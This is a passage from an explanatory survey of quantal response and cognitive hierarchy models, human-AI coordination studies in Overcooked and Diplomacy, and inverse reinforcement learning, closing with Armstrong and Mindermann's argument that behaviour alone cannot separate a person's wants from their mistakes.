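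At the crossing, quantal response can lead to the opposite advice from cognitive hierarchy. With λ at 0.01, drivers go 52% of the time, because gaining about 9 points from going doesn't affect their choice much. Pedestrians know this, and since crossing is worth about −520 points to them, they cross only 0.5% of the time, so the driver should go. With τ at 1.5, cognitive hierarchy predicts that 11% of pedestrians will cross, so the driver should wait. Both models come from laboratory games, and finding out which is more accurate here would require observing pedestrians.

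The two kinds of model can also be combined. *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* (2009) shows that cognitive hierarchy is a special case of a quantal response model in which players underestimate how sensitive others are to payoffs. In its experiments, people made mistakes that depended on payoffs, and in some games they also differed from one another and tended to underestimate others.

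Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, found that a combined model fitted best in six new centipede games. In some rounds the players moved in turn, and in others they chose beforehand when they would take, if at all. Standard game theory treats these as the same game, but people let it go on longer when they chose beforehand, as a version of cognitive hierarchy had predicted. A random player with two turns takes at the first turn half the time when moving in turn, but only a third of the time when choosing beforehand among "take at my first turn", "take at my second turn" and "never take". Thinking players who expect this have more reason to pass when everyone chooses beforehand. Rothe had objected to random play because its probabilities depend on how we list the acts. That seems a fair criticism of random play as advice, but people's actual behaviour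 seems to depend on the list too.

### Can quantal response fit anything?

Researchers usually test quantal response by choosing the λ that best fits the data and seeing how close the fit is. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, questioned how much a good fit shows. The general form of the theory adds a random error to the expected utility of each act, and the player chooses the act with the highest total. The logit formula follows from a particular distribution of errors. Haile and colleagues proved that if the modeller may choose the distribution, quantal response can fit any pattern of play in any single game, provided that every act has some chance of being played. This holds even if the errors average zero and are independent across acts.

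For example, suppose 20% of pedestrians cross but drivers go 90% of the time, even though going is worth −12 and waiting 0. Suppose also that drivers overrate going by 20 points nine times out of ten and underrate it by 180 points the tenth time. These errors average zero, since 0.9 × 20 = 0.1 × 180. Nine times out of ten, going seems to be worth 8, so the driver goes. We could choose errors to fit any other percentage in the same way, so more data from this crossing would never refute the theory.

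Logit quantal response does not have this freedom, because a driver who follows it goes less than half the time when going is worse. But a test of it is partly a test of the logit formula, which one might doubt for other reasons. For instance, people may make larger errors about larger payoffs.

Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Thomas Palfrey replied in 2005 with "regular" quantal response equilibrium, which restricts behaviour directly. It requires that every act has some chance of being chosen, that probabilities change smoothly with expected utilities, that an act becomes more likely when its expected utility rises, and that better acts are more likely than worse ones. The last condition rules out the drivers above. *Quantal Response Equilibrium in Normal-Form Games*, a later chapter on the theory, uses a lopsided version of matching pennies to show that such conditions strongly restrict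 which data the theory allows, even without a particular formula for the errors.

Sugden's version of matching pennies confirms this. The theory requires Ann to play heads more than half the time if Bob plays heads more than a third of the time, and less than half if he plays it less than a third. It requires Bob to play heads more than half the time if Ann plays it less than a third of the time, and less than half if she plays it more than a third. Only about 14% of all possible pairs of frequencies meet these conditions, so the theory could easily have failed.

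The reply therefore answers the charge that quantal response is empty, and Haile and colleagues present their theorem as a problem for testing the theory, not a refutation of it. They recommend testing it across several games while holding the distribution of errors fixed. Forecasters need this too, since the model is meant to predict situations where nobody has collected data. But most studies that Haile and colleagues review estimate a new λ for each game. One formal test rejected a fixed distribution, and Camerer and colleagues found that a fixed distribution predicted poorly across their games.

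### Models learned from large data sets

Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, offer an explanation for why the errors vary from game to game. They generated 2,416 games in which two players each choose between two acts, about 17 times as many games as the largest earlier collection, and collected 93,460 decisions from 4,900 people recruited online. Each person played 20 games without learning the results between them, so the data show how people play a game they are seeing for the first time.

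Zhu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the share of people who would choose each act, and used it as a yardstick. On their scale, a model that always predicts 50–50 scores 0% and the network scores 100%. A score of 100% therefore doesn't mean perfect prediction. They tested all the models on games held back from the fitting:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 24% |
| Level-1 reasoning with quantal response and risk aversion | 82% |
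| Level-2 reasoning, with noise that varies by game | 96% |
| Depth of reasoning and noise both vary by game | 97% |

The older behavioural ideas do much better here than Nash equilibrium. Most of the remaining gap closes when a second neural network sets the amount of noise for each game from its payoff table, while the rest of the model keeps its usual form. People choose nearly at random in some games and come close to the best reply in others. Their ability to work out their own best reply varies more than their ability to predict the other player.

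Play appears to be noisier in harder games. Zhu and colleagues built an index of difficulty from features such as the number of reasoning steps to equilibrium, the trade-offs between acts, and the size and inequality of the payoffs. In a second experiment with 500 new games, people took longer and felt less certain in games that scored higher on the index. The correlations were only 0.23 and 0.24, so the index captures only part of what makes a game hard for a particular person. Still, the results suggest that using a single λ for all games is a mistake, and that a forecaster also needs a theory of what people find difficult. The games were also small and offered only monetary gains, so they are very different from a crossing where someone could die.

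*ElementaryNet* (2025) introduces a neural network that provably cannot represent reasoning about what another player will do. On its own, it predicts people's behaviour far worse than GameNet, the most accurate earlier network for games that people play once. But when modellers add higher-level players who choose best replies, the two predict equally well. So predicting people well seems to require a model of strategic reasoning, though the level-0 behaviour it builds on can be fairly simple.

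*General Social Agents* (2025) instead uses language models as stand-ins for people, with instructions based on theories such as level-k. The training data come from a game in which two people each request between 11 and 20 shekels, and whoever asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets a bonus. The agents then predicted people's choices in other games better than cognitive hierarchy or Nash equilibrium did.

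Language models may also make some of the same mistakes as people. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that, like people, they choose best replies less often as games become more complex. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2026) applies a new form of quantal response to 201,600 choices by OpenAI models. But its cases of people playing against AI combine choices that were collected separately, so they leave out any ways people might play differently against a machine.

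### Planning for a copy of oneself

A machine that has to act among people could use any of these models to predict what they will do and then choose a best reply. Many of the most successful game-playing programs had no such model. They learned by self-play, playing huge numbers of games against copies of themselves. A program trained this way in effect chooses its moves as if its opponent plays the way it does.

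In a two-person zero-sum game, this expectation can be false without doing harm. Self-play methods of the right kind converge on a maximin strategy, which guarantees the machine a minimum payoff whatever the human does, as the right mixture of bridges did for the fugitive. If the human makes a mistake, the machine often gets more. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a machine chooses a branch where it expects the human to limit its payoff to 3. The human chooses badly, and the machine gets 7.

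When the players share a payoff, a machine that plays the best reply to a copy of itself has no guaranteed limit on its loss if its partner plays differently. In Carroll and colleagues' second example, the machine chooses a branch that would give both players 8 if the human continued as the copy would. The human chooses the other continuation, and both get 1, the worst result in the game.

A machine trained with copies of itself can fail with people even when the people make no mistake. A car trained with copies of itself playing the pedestrians might learn that cars go and pedestrians stop. In a town where pedestrians cross and cars wait, they would collide even though both sides were following a good convention. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives language as the clearest case. Agents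 that learned to communicate only with each other would almost certainly not end up speaking English, however long they trained. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, self-trained agents learned to use the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no human partner would immediately guess.

### Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a dish and serve it. Both score 20 points for each soup. Some of the five kitchens were so cramped that the cooks got in each other's way, and others required them to divide the work.

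For each kitchen, the researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people. They split the recordings in half and trained a simple network on each half to imitate what people did next. They used one network as a human model for training an agent and the other in place of a person during testing, so the agent never trained with its test partner. Other agents learned by self-play or by playing with a population of agents.

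The agents trained without human data scored very well when paired with copies of themselves, but with the stand-in for a person they struggled to match even a network that imitated people. The agent trained with the human model did much better. Part of the drop was unavoidable, since the stand-in cooked worse than an optimal agent. But an agent trained with the stand-in itself scored far higher than the agents without human data, so most of their loss came from failing to work with this partner.

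The researchers then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one type of agent in all five kitchens. The agent with the human model scored higher than both others in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant, though smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect the advantage was smaller partly because real people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits, which the simple stand-in could not do.

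Some of these habits were easy to see. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents usually acted as if everyone would move in the same direction, clockwise or anticlockwise, on a given part of the task. They kept bumping into their human partner until the partner gave way. The agent with the human model sometimes kept to its own route and sometimes followed the human's. In another kitchen, the self-play agents used only one of the two pots. They stood waiting for their human partner to deliver a soup from that pot while the partner was filling the other one.

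### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map. They move at the same time, and they often need each other's support to make progress. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

An earlier agent called DORA had learned Diplomacy by self-play without human data. It was superhuman in a two-player version but did badly in the full seven-player game against anyone unlike itself. Both versions are zero-sum, but the guarantee in the zero-sum argument holds only for two players. With seven, the others can combine against a player who doesn't follow their conventions. Self-play has worked well in six-player poker, where cooperation matters much less, so the number of players alone doesn't determine whether it works.

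Bakhtin and colleagues built on a method that starts from a network trained to imitate people. Let τ(a) now be the probability that this network assigns to move a. The planner chooses a policy π that maximises

expected reward − c × D(π, τ)

where D measures how far π is from the imitation of people and c is the weight on staying close to it. (The paper writes λ for this weight.) The solution is roughly

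π(a) ∝ τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/c)

where Q(a) is the expected reward of move a. If τ gives every move the same probability, this is the logit formula from quantal response, with λ equal to 1/c. Otherwise, people's habits give some moves a head start.

Suppose a network that imitates drivers goes 10% of the time at a crossing where the payoff from going is 4.5 higher than from waiting. With c at 10, the planner goes 15% of the time, which is still close to the human habit. With c at 1, it goes 91% of the time. Bakhtin and colleagues use different values of c to represent different kinds of people. Their agent, Diplodocus, assumes that many other players stay close to human habits when it predicts their moves, but uses a low value of c for its own. Its moves are therefore close to the best reply to a realistic forecast.

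The researchers entered two versions of Diplodocus in a tournament of 200 games with 62 human players, from beginners to experts. Each game had one machine and six people, and all players were anonymous. Among the 48 participants who played more than two games, the two versions had the highest average scores. They came first and third on an Elo rating, which adjusts for the strength of the opponents. The researchers also found that an agent that started self-play from an imitation of people still drifted away from ways of playing that work with humans.

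### Doing without human data

Carroll and colleagues had acknowledged that their agent might have done better because its human model behaved erratically, which exposed the agent to a wider range of situations, and not because the model resembled people. They thought this unlikely, but suggested training one agent in many different kitchens to see if it would learn more general habits.

More recent work gives this some support. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, report that Jha and colleagues trained an agent by self-play across many computer-generated kitchens, without using any human data, and that it cooperated well with people. Zhang and colleagues varied the partners as well. They trained several agents separately by self-play, saved copies at early, middle and late stages so that some were less skilled,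 and trained a new agent to cooperate with all of these copies in many kitchens.

In a test with 73 people and two unfamiliar kitchens, this agent scored higher than five others that had trained without human data, and the participants rated it more adaptable and less frustrating. Varying the layouts in training was not always enough by itself. In a simpler task where two agents had to meet at the same goal, an agent that had trained only with itself across many layouts scored about half as much as the new agent when both the partner and the layout were unfamiliar.

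*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) likewise reports that training with varied, imperfect partners helped in a study with 40 people, though scores with people were generally lower than scores between AI agents. Both results show that a machine can sometimes cooperate well with people without copying them. They don't show that human data are useless, since Zhang and colleagues' comparison did not include an agent trained on such data.

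The varied partners still substitute for a human model, because drawing one at random gives probabilities for what the other cook will do. They help only if they cover the kinds of things people do. In *PopGen* (2026), a self-play agent worked with a partner that put ingredients in the pot but never started it. The agent never started it either, so it served no soup, although it fetched a dish about 22 times per game on average. An agent trained with a deliberately varied population sometimes started the pot, and served 0.7 soups per game.

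People can also want something that the designer didn't expect. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) considers a person who dislikes onions and cooks only with tomatoes. An agent trained with varied partners who all aimed for the highest score kept adding onions to the tomato soup, which made the soup worthless. The paper proposes adding partners with their own tastes to the agent's training, even when those tastes lower the score. A designer could not have worked out from the game's scoring rules that some cooks would avoid onions.

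## What inverse reinforcement learning assumes about people

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an analyst infers a person's rewards from their behaviour, much as someone who watched a cook for long enough could work out that the cook avoids onions. Ng and Russell (2000) gave the problem its usual form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The analyst knows the environment (the states, the available actions and how each action changes the state) and knows the person's policy, or has at least seen some of it in use. Economists who study revealed preference have a similar aim, but AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) notes that work on eliciting preferences usually deals with single decisions, while IRL deals with long sequences of them.

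To predict what a person will do tomorrow in the same kitchen, a model could copy the person's past behaviour and ignore rewards. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) explains that the reward function becomes necessary when the environment changes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives an example from Denmark, which has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that there is little record of how Danes behave under a lower tax. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then simulated other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions.

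### The missing term in Bayes' rule

Suppose an office worker receives an expense form on each of ten days. Filling in a form immediately involves 4 units of tedium. Putting it off until the end of the month involves an unknown amount, C, which might be less than 4 if the worker likes to do forms in a batch, or more than 4 if late forms mean hunting for lost receipts. The worker puts off eight of the forms and fills in two immediately. What is C?

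Bayes' rule seems to answer such questions. In the form that Steinhardt and Evans use in an essay on IRL, the probability of a reward function R, given actions a₁, a₂ and so on in states s₁, s₂ and so on, is

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

The first factor, P(R), is how probable R seemed beforehand. The other factors make up the likelihood, and each is the probability that the person takes a given action in a given state if R describes what they want.

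As with the teenager who might start smoking, R alone doesn't determine these probabilities, so the likelihood is undefined until we choose a planner p. P(a | s, R) is then the probability of action a in state s under the policy p(R).

An analyst who is unsure about the planner can give probabilities to several. If the planner is independent of what the person wants, the likelihood becomes

P(behaviour | R) = Σ P(p) × P(behaviour | p, R)

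where the sum covers all the planners under consideration. This spreads the bet, but the analyst still has to supply the list of planners and their probabilities.

### Optimal choice

Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behaviour is optimal. Under this assumption, the office worker puts off every form if C is below 4 and none if C is above 4. Putting off some forms and doing others at once is optimal only if C is exactly 4, when the worker is indifferent between the two. The inference is also sensitive to mistakes. If the worker had put off all ten forms, any C up to 4 would fit, but doing just one of them at once by mistake would rule out every value except 4.

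Even when people behave optimally, many reward functions fit what they do. For example, a reward function that gives every action in every state the same reward fits any behaviour, because no action can be a mistake. Ng and Russell regarded such cases as a key difficulty. They suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the largest margin. According to Rawat and Rust, a later version required a larger margin over policies that differ more from the observed one.

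Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected that often no reward function makes the observed behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. The office worker is an example because, as in matching pennies, a mixture of two acts can't be better than both. The largest possible margin is therefore zero, at C = 4.

A rule for choosing among reward functions is also an assumption about what people want. Rawat and Rust report Ramachandran and Amir's result that the original margin rule amounts to a Bayesian best guess with a prior that favours sparse rewards, which means assuming that people care about only a few things.

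The ambiguity is harmless for some purposes. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed that a machine can perform nearly as well as an expert, as measured by the expert's own reward function, without recovering that function. Suppose a driver's reward is a weighted sum of features such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. A machine that matches the driver's average on every feature earns the same average reward whatever the weights are. But it hasn't learned the weights, so it may have no way to choose well on roads where it can't match those averages.

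### Noisily rational choice

Most later methods allow for errors with the noisily rational, or Boltzmann, planner. It uses the same formula as logit quantal response:

P(a | s) = e^(λQ(s, a)) / Σ e^(λQ(s, b))

Q(s, a), which takes the place of expected utility, is the reward for taking action a now plus the expected value of everything that follows. As before, λ is the person's sensitivity to differences in value. Dividing the probabilities of two actions and taking the logarithm gives

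ln [P(a | s) / P(b | s)] = λ × [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)]

The office worker put off four times as many forms as they did at once. The scaled difference in value is therefore ln 4, or about 1.39, in favour of putting a form off. With λ at 1, putting it off costs 4 − 1.39, or about 2.6. With λ at 5, it costs 3.7, and with λ at 0.5 only 1.2. All three pairs of numbers fit the ten days equally well, so the analyst has to get λ from somewhere else. (Ten forms is also a small sample. A worker who didn't care either way would put off at least eight of them about 5% of the time.)

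Ziebart and colleagues derived a similar formula in a different way. They looked for a probability distribution over whole paths through the environment, one that reproduces the average features of the observed paths. Many distributions do this, so they chose the one with the greatest entropy, which favours no path more than the data require. In an environment without chance events, this distribution makes a path's probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

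They tried this on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose cabs recorded over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. They used a fifth of the usable trips to estimate how much the drivers disliked various turns and kinds of road. They then predicted the route of each of 7,403 other trips from its start and destination. On average, the predicted route covered 79% of the driver's actual route by distance, compared with 75% for a margin method and 72% for the fastest route. The gain over the fastest route is modest, perhaps because taxi drivers mostly want to get there quickly.

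The meaning of "noisily rational" depends on whether the noise applies to whole paths or to each turn. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good routes from A to B. At A, the driver takes either route 3 or a road that later splits into routes 1 and 2. If the noise applies to whole paths, each route has a probability of 1/3. If it applies to each turn separately, route 3 has a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/4 each. Suppose drivers take each route a third of the time, so that twice as many take the road that splits as take route 3. An analyst who assumes noise at each turn would wrongly conclude that the road that splits is better by ln 2, or about 0.69, in units of the noise scale.

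People seem to make inferences of this kind about each other. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, showed people animations of a figure moving through a simple maze and asked them what it was trying to reach. They compared the answers with those of a Bayesian model that assumes the figure is noisily rational, and found quantitative evidence that people reason in roughly this way. Earlier studies they cite found that babies of six to twelve months expect a moving figure to take an efficient route to its goal. This is evidence about how people interpret behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the people they observe are noisily rational.

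In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) avoid the noise formula. They object that likelihood methods tend to assign high rewards to whatever people do often, even if it isn't good for them. Instead, the analyst assumes an upper limit on how much each person loses by not behaving optimally, and keeps every reward function consistent with all the limits. If we assume that the office worker loses at most 0.5 per form on average, C can be anything from 1.5 to about 4.6. This range reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure would, and it narrows as the analyst adds people with different habits. But the method's guarantees hold only if the assumed limits are correct, and those limits are themselves claims about how well people choose.

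### The same formula in economics

Economists arrived at nearly the same method more than a decade before Ng and Russell. In dynamic discrete choice, a field Rust helped found in the 1980s, they infer preferences from sequences of decisions. Rawat and Rust show that the two fields use nearly the same mathematics but interpret it differently.

In the economists' model, people make no errors. Each action has an extra reward that the person can see but the analyst can't, and this reward varies from one occasion to the next. If the extra rewards are drawn independently from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the person's choices look random to the analyst and follow the Boltzmann formula exactly.

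On this view, the office worker had good reasons for doing two forms right away, such as a quiet afternoon. An analyst who attributes the noise to error would say that the worker made a mistake on those two days. Both would estimate the same C but disagree about whether to help the worker put off all ten forms. The ten choices can't show which view is right, because both views assign them the same probabilities.

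Rawat and Rust acknowledge other assumptions. Economists often assume they know a person's discount factor, the number between 0 and 1 by which a reward is multiplied for each step of delay. They also usually assume "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs about what will happen match the true probabilities. IRL methods that learn directly from recorded behaviour, without modelling the environment, assume this implicitly. Rawat and Rust add that people evidently aren't perfect optimisers, since no human can beat the best chess programs, and that there is still little work on inferring the rewards of people with limited rationality.

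### What stays ambiguous with the right planner

Even an analyst who has the right planner can't recover the reward function completely. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists three reasons why, when people choose optimally. A constant reward fits any behaviour. Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which behaviour is optimal. And the observed behaviour may be optimal under two quite different reward functions.

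Noise removes some of this ambiguity. A person with a constant reward would choose completely at random, so a constant reward no longer fits all behavior. But the predicted choices still don't change if we add the same amount to every reward, or if we double the rewards and halve λ.

A larger ambiguity remains because people choose actions partly for their later consequences. Cao and colleagues proved that the analyst can pick any value for being in each state, and exactly one reward function will fit both those values and the observed policy. With n states and k actions in each, there are nk rewards to find, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. The analyst can therefore choose n numbers freely, one for each state.

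For example, suppose someone walks from home through a park to a café, with a discount factor of 0.9. Under one reward function, going from the park into the café has a reward of 10 and everything else has a reward of 0. Under another, setting out into the park has a reward of 9, going on to the café has a reward of 0 and turning back has a reward of −10. From home, the walk to the café is worth 9 under both functions. In the park, going on is better than turning back by the same amount under both. The two reward functions therefore predict the same behaviour.

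The two reward functions predict different behavior if someone locks the park gate, so that anyone who sets out ends up back at home. Under the first, the walker has no reason to set out. Under the second, the walker would keep setting out all day to collect the 9s. An analyst who chose the second would have predicted every walk correctly until the gate was locked. Rawat and Rust give the practical example of a self-driving car, which may do well in the city where its designers inferred its reward function and then fail on rural roads.

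The first of two common remedies is to observe more. Cao and colleagues proved that the analyst can recover the rewards, up to an added constant, by observing behaviour under the same reward function with two different discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact conditions under which two such observations are enough. But the analyst has to know the discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) reports a small test with two experts in which every pair of assumed discount factors led to a reward function that fitted the behaviour perfectly, but about 40% of these reward functions did badly on new tasks.

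The other remedy is to fix one reward in each state by assumption. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people reading serial fiction in which Lee and colleagues assumed that giving up on a story is worth 0. We did the same with the office worker by setting the cost of doing a form at once to 4. If that cost is really 6, the noisily rational estimate of C with λ at 1 rises from 2.6 to 4.6, and the model fits exactly as well.

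### What the planners assume besides rationality

A planner has to specify more than how accurately a person maximises reward. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, treat the person's discount factor and beliefs about the environment as separate inputs, alongside what the person wants. They note that the vast majority of existing methods assume people who are ideal or close to it, and infer only the wants. The usual planners make at least seven further assumptions:

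| Usual assumption | Example of how it fails |
|---|---|
| The person knows the relevant facts | Someone walks to a café that has already closed, and seems to have wanted a walk |
| The person saw every option on the analyst's list | A commuter who hasn't heard of the new bus seems to dislike it |
| The analyst knows how far ahead the person plans | A student who works through dull exercises for a distant exam seems to enjoy them |
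| The analyst knows the person's discount factor | An impatient person who saves little seems not to mind being poor in old age |
| Errors are independent of each other | Someone misreads a timetable once and takes the slow train for a month, which counts as 20 separate votes for the slow train |
| Wants stay the same | Someone who changes their mind halfway down the street seems to be wandering |
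| Being watched makes no difference | A driver who brakes for speed cameras seems to like driving slowly |

The closed café example comes from Steinhardt and Evans, who stress that good predictions may not reveal such failures. They imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal but gets a few details wrong could easily do worse. An analyst who judges models by their predictions would then choose the one that is badly wrong about what the person wants.

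The analyst also has to decide what counts as an action. In another of their examples, an attacker hits a pilot, who hits back by reflex. Any software that labels the pilot's movements as actions has to assume whether hitting back is evidence of what the pilot values, and IRL can't learn this from the video because the pilot's thoughts aren't in it.

Baker and colleagues show that an analyst can relax some of these assumptions. One of their models lets the figure in the maze change its goal along the way. But their figures still know the whole maze, so a wrong turn can't result from a false belief.

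An analyst can also infer beliefs instead of wants, by assuming that the wants are known. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that servers care only about winning the game. They then used where the players served to infer how likely the players thought each serve was to succeed, and attributed the players' poor choices to distorted beliefs. The assumption is plausible in tennis because the rules define winning, but an office worker's aims are harder to determine.

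### A strong pull towards the present

The office worker may also be a procrastinator. Suppose the worker is noisily rational with λ = 1 but, when deciding, treats any later cost as half its true size. The worker then compares a cost of 4 now with a later cost C that feels like C/2. Putting off eight forms out of ten still implies a difference of 1.39 in favour of delay, but this is now the difference the worker feels. So 4 − C/2 = 1.39, and C is about 5.2.

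| Planner | Inferred cost of putting off a form | Better for the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 4 | No difference |
| Noisily rational, λ = 1 | 2.6 | Putting it off |
| Noisily rational, λ = 1, feels later costs at half their size | 5.2 | Doing it at once |

The last two rows both give an 80% probability of putting off a form, so the worker's record can't be used to choose between them. But an office assistant program should leave the worker alone if the second row is right and send a reminder if the third is. The third row also assumes that halving later costs is a mistake, when the worker might simply care less about next month and so want to put the forms off.

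Choosing the wrong planner can also make an analyst very confident in the wrong value of C. Suppose the third row is right but the analyst considers only the second planner. The ten forms will then seem to support a C of 2.6 over the true 5.2 by about 1,600 to one. Another ten days like these would raise those odds to more than two million to one.

Steinhardt and Evans found something similar in a simulation. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last day. After six days, an IRL model that assumes noisily rational choice assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she does it, the estimate returns to about where it started, because the model now treats her behavior on all nine days as noise. A second model, which allows for the possibility that Alice overweights the present, never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

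It could help to have the office worker decide about each form a day in advance. Both costs would then lie in the future and feel half their size, so the procrastinator would choose to do about 65% of the forms at once, while the worker in the second row would still choose only 20%. This would separate two planners that the analyst had already thought of. But Armstrong and Mindermann proved that if the analyst allows every possible planner, even a person's complete policy is not enough to separate wants from mistakes.

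## Why behaviour alone cannot separate wants from mistakes

Suppose a canteen offers cake and salad, and a man always takes the cake. He may like cake better, he may wish he ate salad but find sugar hard to resist, or he may not care and take the cake out of habit. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the analyst has the best data anyone could hope for, the man's complete policy, which is what he would do in every situation he could meet, including after a health scare, with his doctor at the next table, or with the salad at half price.

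A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with the policy π if p(R) = π. If the man eats cake, he may love cake and make no errors, or he may love salad and have no willpower. Each explanation is a compatible pair. All compatible pairs predict the same behaviour in every situation, so watching the man for longer can't help the analyst choose between them.

### Any reward function fits any policy

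Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

To prove the theorem, let p be the planner that produces π for every reward function. Then p(R) = π, as required.

They call this proof trivial. The analyst can also learn very little about the planner from behaviour. It rules out only planners that cannot produce π under any reward function, such as one that always takes the salad.

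The ambiguity in the previous section was milder. If an analyst knew the right planner, only one number per state was left undetermined, and the analyst could often determine it by observing the person in other environments. When the planner is also unknown, every reward function remains possible, and observing other environments may not help. Armstrong and Mindermann connect this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

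Bayes' rule doesn't help either, because observing behaviour doesn't change the relative odds of explanations that fit the behaviour equally well. If the analyst starts out thinking that the person is three times as likely to be a cake lover as a salad lover with no willpower, the analyst will still think so after seeing everything the person does.

### The regret bound

Now suppose a machine orders the man's lunch and tries to serve his reward function without knowing what it is. Its regret is the reward it would have earned with the best possible policy minus the reward it actually earns. Whatever policy m the machine follows,

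max Reg(m, R) ≥ ½ × max Reg(m′, R)

where the first maximum covers every reward function R, and the second covers every R and every policy m′ the machine could have followed. So some reward function always leaves the machine with at least half the worst possible regret.

Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. The proof pairs each reward function with its reverse:

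1. Choose the R with the largest gap between the best total reward, B, and the worst, W. The worst possible regret is then B − W.
2. If the machine earns V under R, its regret is B − V.
3. Under −R, every total changes sign. The best total is now −W and the machine earns −V, so its regret is V − W.
4. The two regrets add up to B − W whatever V is, so at least one of them is at least half of B − W.

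For example, suppose cake is worth 1 and salad −1. A machine that always orders cake has a regret of 0 per lunch if these rewards are right and 2 if the true rewards are the reverse. A machine that chooses by tossing a coin has an average regret of 1 per lunch in both cases. That is half the worst possible regret, and no policy can guarantee less.

Everitt and colleagues studied machines with unreliable reward signals. In one example, a household robot gets the highest possible reward reading when it stands in the shower. The obvious explanation is that water has damaged the sensor, but if every kind of fault is possible, the shower reading could be correct and the reading for baking a cake could be wrong. The fault here plays the same role as the planner in the canteen example, since both could be anything.

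The bound concerns the worst case, so it doesn't mean that the machine will usually order badly. Researchers often get around such "no free lunch" theorems by assuming that simple explanations are more probable than complex ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to argue that this assumption is not enough to find out what a person wants.

### Three degenerate pairs

The argument uses three compatible pairs of planner and reward function that anyone can build from a policy π without understanding the person. The first pairs a greedy planner, which takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward function R_π that gives 1 to the action π takes in each state and 0 to every other action. The second pairs a planner that takes the action with the *lowest* immediate reward with the reward function −R_π, which gives −1 to the action π takes and 0 to every other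 action. The third pairs an indifferent planner, which produces π whatever the rewards are, with a reward of 0 for everything.

| Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | What the man wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | Whatever he does |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | Anything except what he does |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Nothing in particular |

The greedy pair might be right about what he wanted in the canteen. It is degenerate because it assumes he wanted to do everything he does, which implies that if he misreads a timetable and misses his train, he wanted to miss it.

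### The simplicity argument

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. A typical simplicity prior halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit of program. Their argument has five steps:

1. No compatible pair is much simpler than the policy. A program that produces p and R becomes a program for π if we add the short instruction "apply the planner to the reward function".
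2. The degenerate pairs are hardly more complex than the policy. Given a program for π, a short instruction such as "give 1 to the action π takes and 0 to the rest" is enough to build R_π, and the greedy planner is also short.
3. It follows that no compatible pair is much simpler than the degenerate ones.
4. Reversing a pair costs almost nothing. Let −p be the planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R, and the program needs only two extra minus signs.
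5. The intuitively right pair, which matches human judgements about what the man wants and where he goes wrong, is considerably more complex than the policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the first four steps for any programming language in which the instructions are short. They leave it to intuition which languages count as "reasonable" in this sense. Step 5 is a conjecture, which they can't state formally because a formal definition of the right pair would probably solve the whole problem.

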